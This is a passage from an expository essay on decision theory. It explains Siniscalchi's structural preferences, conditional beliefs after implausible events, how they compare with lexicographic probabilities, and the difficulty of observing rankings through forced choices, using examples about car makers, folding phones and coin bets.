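Siniscalchi keeps both axioms for consequences on their own and for the *plausible part* of each event the agent might observe. The plausible part is what remains of the event after we remove the observable events that are implausible given it. For the car maker at the start, it is the single state in which neither technology works. Within each plausible part, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

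Siniscalchi strengthens one axiom of expected utility theory. The standard axiom requires only that the agent prefer some consequence to another. He requires this to hold given each event she might observe, so none of these events can be null. This assumption matters because it makes the commuter care, at least when breaking ties, about what she gets in a strike.

Any ranking that satisfies these eight axioms determines a unique conditional probability system and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit (Theorem 1). Together these define a structural preference, in which the agent prefers *f* to *g* when *f* eventually has higher expected utility under every perturbation. The original ranking must include all of these preferences and may include others. Structural preferences are therefore the most cautious rankings from which an observer can recover the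 agent's beliefs after implausible events.

A ranking with extra preferences is easy to construct. Suppose a firm uses only the perturbation in which batteries are far more likely to work than fuel cells, and prefers one act to another if the first is better under every measure in that sequence. Its ranking satisfies all eight axioms, and the firm has the same conditional beliefs as the first car maker, but it prefers a bet on batteries to a bet on fuel cells.

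Theorem 2 adds an axiom that excludes such extras, so that the ranking is exactly a structural preference. The axiom is simplest when any two observable events are either nested or don't overlap. It then requires that if the agent prefers *f* to *g*, she would still prefer *f* given some observable event, even after we mixed *f* with some consequence and *g* with a better one. Every state in which *g* gives the better result must also belong to such an event. Siniscalchi has a more complicated version for overlapping events like the car maker's. The extra preference for batteries violates this version because fuel cells are the better bet in the state where only they work, and no suitable event contains that state.

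All of this requires only the agent's initial ranking. Siniscalchi objects to Myerson's separate ranking for each event because nobody can observe the same person's choices under both of two mutually exclusive events, such as a strike and no strike.

### Compared with an ordered list of beliefs

Lexicographic probabilities also let disbelieved events break ties and need only one ranking. But an agent with an ordered list of measures has to compare her disbelieved events. If the car maker's list gives every state a positive probability in at least one measure, either one long shot appears in an earlier measure than the other, or both first appear in the same measure with a definite ratio between their probabilities. A firm that knows very little about either technology may have no opinion about how they compare.

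Siniscalchi (2020), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, an earlier draft of the 2026 paper, relates the two theories. Many lists can produce the same conditional beliefs, and an agent structurally prefers *f* to *g* exactly when every such list ranks *f* above *g*. For the first car maker, some lists put batteries before fuel cells and others put them after, so it has no preference between the two projects.

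In the draft's example, Apple is certain that no competitor will develop a folding phone. Samsung might develop one and then, even more surprisingly, a folding tablet. Huawei might also develop a folding phone. Apple would have to be surprised twice before it saw Samsung's tablet, and only once before it saw Huawei's phone. Apple may still find Huawei's phone less plausible than both of Samsung's products, so the number of surprises doesn't determine which product is less plausible. Apple can compare Samsung's tablet with Samsung's phone because the tablet can come only after the phone.

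Structural preferences are also more cautious about ordinary events. Suppose an agent gives a coin probability 1/2 of landing heads and 1/2 of landing tails, and is certain that it won't land on its edge. One bet wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Another pays 1 if the coin lands on its edge and nothing otherwise. Both have an expected value of zero. A tiny probability of the edge would favour the second bet, but an equally tiny bias towards heads would favour the first. Some perturbations include such a bias, so she can't rank the two bets. Siniscalchi uses a case with these probabilities to prove that no ordered list represents this agent's preferences.

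Implausible events therefore break a tie only between plans that give equally good results in every state with positive probability, not just on average. The bets on Ann's strategy meet this condition because neither pays Bob anything if she stays out.

### Forced choices and plans made in advance

Siniscalchi suggests observing a ranking of acts by asking the car maker to choose between acts *f* and *g* while it is deciding about its research. A fair coin then determines whether it receives the result of its research or of the act it chose. If the car maker satisfies the independence axiom and prefers *f*, it will choose *f*.

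But if the agent can't rank *f* and *g*, it will still choose one of them, and the observer may mistake this for a preference. Siniscalchi mentions recent methods that let subjects avoid making a single choice, which experimenters might be able to adapt. He also suggests checking an apparent preference against the additional axiom in Theorem 2, which would expose some forced choices. The betting procedure from 2022 avoids the problem for beliefs given a single event, because a structurally rational player strictly prefers one of the bets unless her probability is exactly the number the experimenter chose. But it can't reveal which of two long shots the car maker thinks is more likely if the car maker has no view.

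The axioms also assume that an agent judges a strategy only by the act it produces, meaning the consequence it gives her in each state. Siniscalchi leaves relaxing this assumption to future work. It seems reasonable for a firm with a research budget, but the experiments on punishment give reason to doubt it for people. In Brandts and Charness's experiment, twice as many subjects punished a liar after being deceived as planned to do so beforehand, though the plan and the response led to the same payments. A person in Bob's position could sincerely report that he would ignore an insult, bet in accordance with his beliefs, and still retaliate when insulted.
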